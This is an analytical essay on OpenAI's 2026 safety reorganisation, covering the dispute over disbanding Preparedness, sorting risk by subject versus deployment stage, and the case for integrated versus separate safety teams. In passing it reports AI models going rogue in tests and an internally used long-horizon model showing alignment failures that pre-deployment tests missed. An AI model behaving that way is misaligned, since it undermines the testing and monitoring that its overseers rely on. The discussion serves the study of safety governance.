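In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July and given responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber risk to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, described the change as streamlining.

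An OpenAI spokesperson told several outlets, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain, "our head of safety".

Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologises for inaccurate information and says the only change was that Scandinaro no longer led the team. Constantin added OpenAI's reply to her article but left the original text in place, noting that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. According to O'Brien, Scandinaro would now focus on what happens if AI systems can improve themselves repeatedly.

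Both sides agree that the work continues and that different people are responsible for different subjects, but they disagree about whether those people and their staff still form a team. Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost a job.

OpenAI and the Financial Times may disagree only about what counts as a disbanded team. Suppose the cyber specialists now sit with the security engineers, and the biologists sit with the people who build biological safeguards. OpenAI could honestly call them the Preparedness team if they all report to Jain and meet every week, and the Financial Times could honestly call the same team disbanded because it has no head of its own and its members work in other groups.

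OpenAI's description is right in substance if the specialists share a budget and someone below Jain signs a combined assessment of each model, while the Financial Times's is right if each subject lead hires and reports separately. OpenAI said in its reply that the leads for the three subjects, whom it did not name, reported to Jain. It did not mention anyone in Scandinaro's old position, which makes the Financial Times's description somewhat more likely to be right.

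Jain's position is slightly unclear too. Chen had appointed her interim head of Safety Systems in July, but a month later the company was calling her head of safety, with no "interim". Under either title, she was responsible for both everyday and catastrophic harms, which two different people had handled in 2023.

OpenAI kept the rules in its Preparedness Framework through these changes. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, and said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). Disbanding a team would not have released the company from those rules, though it might have made them harder to apply well.

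### Subject and stage instead of time

The three research leads cover the same subjects as the three tracked categories in the 2025 framework. This solves one problem with the 2023 division. Under that division, responsibility for a model that could help write malware passed from Preparedness to Safety Systems on the day OpenAI released it, at least on paper. A cybersecurity lead can follow that model throughout testing and deployment.

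Dividing the work by subject creates a different problem when a danger crosses subjects. For example, an agent might break into a cloud provider to get more chips, then use them to train a better version of itself. The cyber lead would be responsible for the break-in and the self-improvement lead for the training, and each might think the other's half is the important one.

OpenAI published a second way of sorting the work on 18 November 2026. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company follows a model through three stages:

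1. **Research.** OpenAI is still training the model and running experiments on it.
2. **Internal deployment.** OpenAI's own staff use the model for their work, before or without a public release.
3. **External deployment.** Customers and the public use it.

The main addition is the middle stage, which covers models that only employees use. In 2023 OpenAI divided models into those under development and those in use, and these models fell somewhere between the two. By 2026 that was a serious omission, because employees were giving agents long tasks and wide access to the company's systems.

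OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company had trained for long-running tasks and made available to a limited number of staff. They saw new kinds of failure that the pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access and used what it had learned to write new tests and improve the model's alignment. If the company had counted only public release as deployment, customers might have been the first to find those failures.

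In 2023, OpenAI treated misalignment mostly as a problem for Superalignment and for systems nobody had built yet. In the stages it described in November, OpenAI tests alignment during internal use and guards against both misuse and misalignment after release. This approach fits the evidence from 2025 and 2026 much better than the 2023 division did.

OpenAI's public sequence, however, has no stage for a hypothetical superintelligence, which took up a third of the 2023 diagram. The sequence begins when there is a model to train, and Superalignment was supposed to begin years before that. OpenAI's alignment researchers may well be working on the problem, and Scandinaro's new subject is close to it.

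### The case for integration

Safety staff who work inside research can ask for different training data or a different reward while the model is still easy to change, and they hear about strange results the same day. A separate team may not get the model until it is nearly finished and the launch date is set. Chen made this case in July, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made it again in August, promising "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

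Several AI safety experts outside OpenAI had made this argument two years earlier, after Superalignment closed. They told The Information that separating the team might have been a mistake from the start, because it can set researchers against one another. Superalignment's history partly supports them, since the team had its own name, leaders and mission and still couldn't get the chips it asked for.

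The long-running model is the best example of integration working. People using it noticed the failures, and people who could retrain it fixed them. Another example is from the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests. This shows that a safety organisation under a research executive could at least produce a result that stopped a launch. The cancellation would be better evidence if OpenAI had said who made the decision and whether anyone had argued against it.

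### The case for separation

The Information also reported a worry that the 2024 arrangement seemed to put more power directly under Altman. The 2026 arrangement raises a similar difficulty one level down. Glaese is responsible for both research and safety, so she has to resolve conflicts between them herself. She may do this conscientiously, but staff who think she has chosen wrongly have to appeal to someone above their own department head.

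A second argument for separation is about adding up. Constantin wrote that after the change "no single team now holds the whole picture", and simple arithmetic shows why somebody should. Suppose OpenAI is willing to accept a 3% chance of a severe incident from a new model. The cyber, biological and self-improvement leads each estimate a 2% chance in their own subject, so each of them is satisfied. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one incident is

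$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^3 \approx 5.9\%$$

which is nearly double the limit. The estimates would be much rougher in practice, and OpenAI does not set its thresholds this way. The problem doesn't depend on the exact numbers, though. Three people can each be right about their own subject while nobody notices that the total is too high.

The Safety Advisory Group could add up the risks, since it already judges the risk that remains in each model. This answers much of Constantin's point. But the group works from reports that other people write, and its members have other jobs. A standing team with its own head would be more likely to look for risks that no single report covers.

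### Robinson's criticism

David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team until he quit in the autumn of 2026 and explained why in The Atlantic. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*, quotes his view that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and that this approach no longer works now that AI is so capable. He wrote that his former colleagues were clever and hard-working, but that OpenAI was not taking enough care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next". He cited its failure to stop its models going rogue in tests.

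Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power stations, which use layers of backup and slow planning so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring. It also said it was making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

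The two sides were closer on method than this exchange suggests. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, days before the essay, OpenAI said it should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. A safety case is a full, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough, like those that aviation and nuclear engineers already write. OpenAI called such cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that AI companies could yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors.

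Chen and Robinson disagree about pace. Chen took faster training and shorter release cycles as given, and reorganised the safety teams to keep up with them. Robinson thought the pace itself was the problem. If he is right, moving safety staff closer to the models will help them find more faults, but it will not give them more time to look. A fixed launch date had already compressed the safety review of GPT-4o, even though OpenAI had a separate Preparedness team at the time. A separate team therefore does not solve the problem either, unless it can also change the launch date.

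Robinson's account has the usual limits of a resignation essay, and he did not argue for bringing back the three teams. But it deserves more weight than most outside criticism because he had worked inside the integrated organisation and was not complaining that OpenAI had shut him out of research.

Integration and separation suit different tasks, so good examples of one don't refute the case for the other. Finding a fault and retraining the model is work for people close to the model, while deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable is better left to someone who isn't responsible for the launch schedule. In November 2026 OpenAI took a step towards separating the second task by bringing in outsiders. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first organisations to examine OpenAI's alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside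 the company, with rules for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. These assessors can give an independent opinion of what they are shown. The programme is a pilot, however, and OpenAI still needs someone on its own staff whose main job is to worry about the overall risk.
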